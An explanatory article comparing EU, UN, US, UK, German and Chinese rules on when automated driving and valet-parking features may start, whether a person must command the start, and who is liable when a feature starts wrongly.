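The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they initially limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the EU set detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user, as a step towards lifting that limit for these systems.

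The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a trip as starting with the car's check of all the safety conditions for activation. In normal operation, the feature can start only in a parking space or a designated handover area. If the feature is not designed to allow occupants, it may operate only when no person or animal is inside the car. In one test, the assessor places an object close to the car to represent the smallest road user the car can detect, and the car must not set off.

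The requirement for a human command is less clear. The tests begin with a "trip request", but the clauses on activation do not specify who must make it, so a car park's computer could presumably do so. The car may also resume automatically. If a positioning error makes it appear to have left its ODD, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is inside. Both rules are easier to accept at a maximum of 30 km/h in a car park than on a motorway.

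### What American law leaves open

No US federal standard specifies where a Level 2 system may start or whether a person must start it. A manufacturer may therefore prevent the system from starting anywhere but on motorways, state that limit only in the manual, or set no limit. It may also let the system start itself. NHTSA can act if it decides that a design is a safety defect, as it did before the Tesla recall.

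In 2026, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how Level 2 systems work with other safety technology, how to keep drivers engaged, how to reduce complacency and misuse, and what maximum speeds are appropriate. The request does not mention blocking the systems on unsuitable roads, which the NTSB had asked manufacturers to do in 2017, or requiring a human command for every start. "Misuse" could include driving on the wrong roads, but the department could write the guidelines without addressing that.

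The NTSB made a more specific request for records of refused starts, asking that the federal rule on event data recorders be amended to cover system availability, "engagement and activation denial", alerts to the driver, and faults. Together, the first two would let an investigator distinguish a driver who never tried to start the feature from one whose attempt was refused. They would also show when the feature started in a place where it should have been unavailable.

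Event data recorders save only the seconds around a crash. When an automated system refuses to start, the driver usually continues by hand, so the recorder would not save the refusal. Measuring how often a check is wrong would require manufacturers to report refusals from ordinary driving as well.

In 2017 the agency recommended that the department define what data cars should record about automated control, and that NHTSA require that data. It has now closed those recommendations as superseded and marked the government's response unacceptable.

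American support for Global Technical Regulation 26 does not fill the gap. The regulation covers automated driving systems, a category that excludes Level 2. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation must begin its own process for considering it but need not adopt it. In January 2026, the United States said it intended to publish the draft for public comment.

### Who answers for a wrong start

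If a feature starts just before a line of cones because its check missed them, and the car hits a roadworker, prosecution and compensation are mostly matters for national law. The UN regulations determine whether the manufacturer may sell the car, but they differ in who they assume is driving. Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible when using a Level 2 system. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, the usual view is that the driver is ultimately responsible for driver assistance and the manufacturer for fully automated driving.

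In a Level 2 car, responsibility falls first on the driver, who should have seen the cones and taken over. The manufacturer is most at risk of being held responsible if the system detected that it was outside its boundaries and started anyway, or if the company misdescribed what the system could detect. If the company described the system accurately and it failed to detect the cones, the manufacturer may not have broken any rule. This gives manufacturers less incentive to improve detection, because a system with a better detector must refuse to start more often.

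British law deals with the decision to start more directly. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 created an insurance framework for automated vehicles, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then claim against whoever was at fault. But the insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car begin driving itself when this was not appropriate. A driver who turns the system on after seeing cones could lose compensation. If the car's check had passed and the cones were out of sight, it would be hard to call the accident wholly the driver's fault.

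The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will add a system of authorisation, under which a company will be responsible for how each authorised car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the feature is engaged, but will have to respond to a takeover request. The exact moment of activation will therefore matter legally, because a driver who wrongly believed the feature had started would not have this immunity. The government planned to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027.

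Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to use highly automated features only for their intended use, as defined in the manufacturer's system description. The car must warn the driver when use conflicts with that description, which is a weaker requirement than preventing the feature from starting. Anyone who activates the feature still counts as the driver, even while the car steers, and must take over when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that the conditions for intended use no longer hold. The vehicle's keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault. In a car approved under Regulation 157, the feature will also not start on an ordinary road.

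For automated valet parking, the European Commission makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even when another company runs the system. The manufacturer therefore cannot blame the car park operator for a missing check, although this does not determine who compensates an injured pedestrian.

In the United States, state courts mostly decide this matter case by case. The Miami jury that divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver had no federal rule on where Autopilot could start, so both sides had to argue about what a reasonable design would have done.

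### The rules side by side

In January 2026, China was still developing a national standard corresponding to Regulation 171, along with a regulation on automated driving that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

| Rules | Must the vehicle refuse to start outside its conditions? | Must a person command the start? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | Yes | Yes |
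| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Only if it detects that it is outside them | Once per journey, after which it may start from standby |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The manufacturer must show that the system is safe, and draft guidance covers activation outside the ODD | The guidance wording covers starts with or without a command |
| EU valet parking | Yes | A trip request, from an unspecified source |
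| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation |
| German Road Traffic Act (highly automated features) | It must alert the driver to unintended use | The Act treats whoever activates the feature as the driver |
| China (Level 2) | Standard in development in January 2026 | Standard in development in January 2026 |
| US federal law (Level 2) | No | No |
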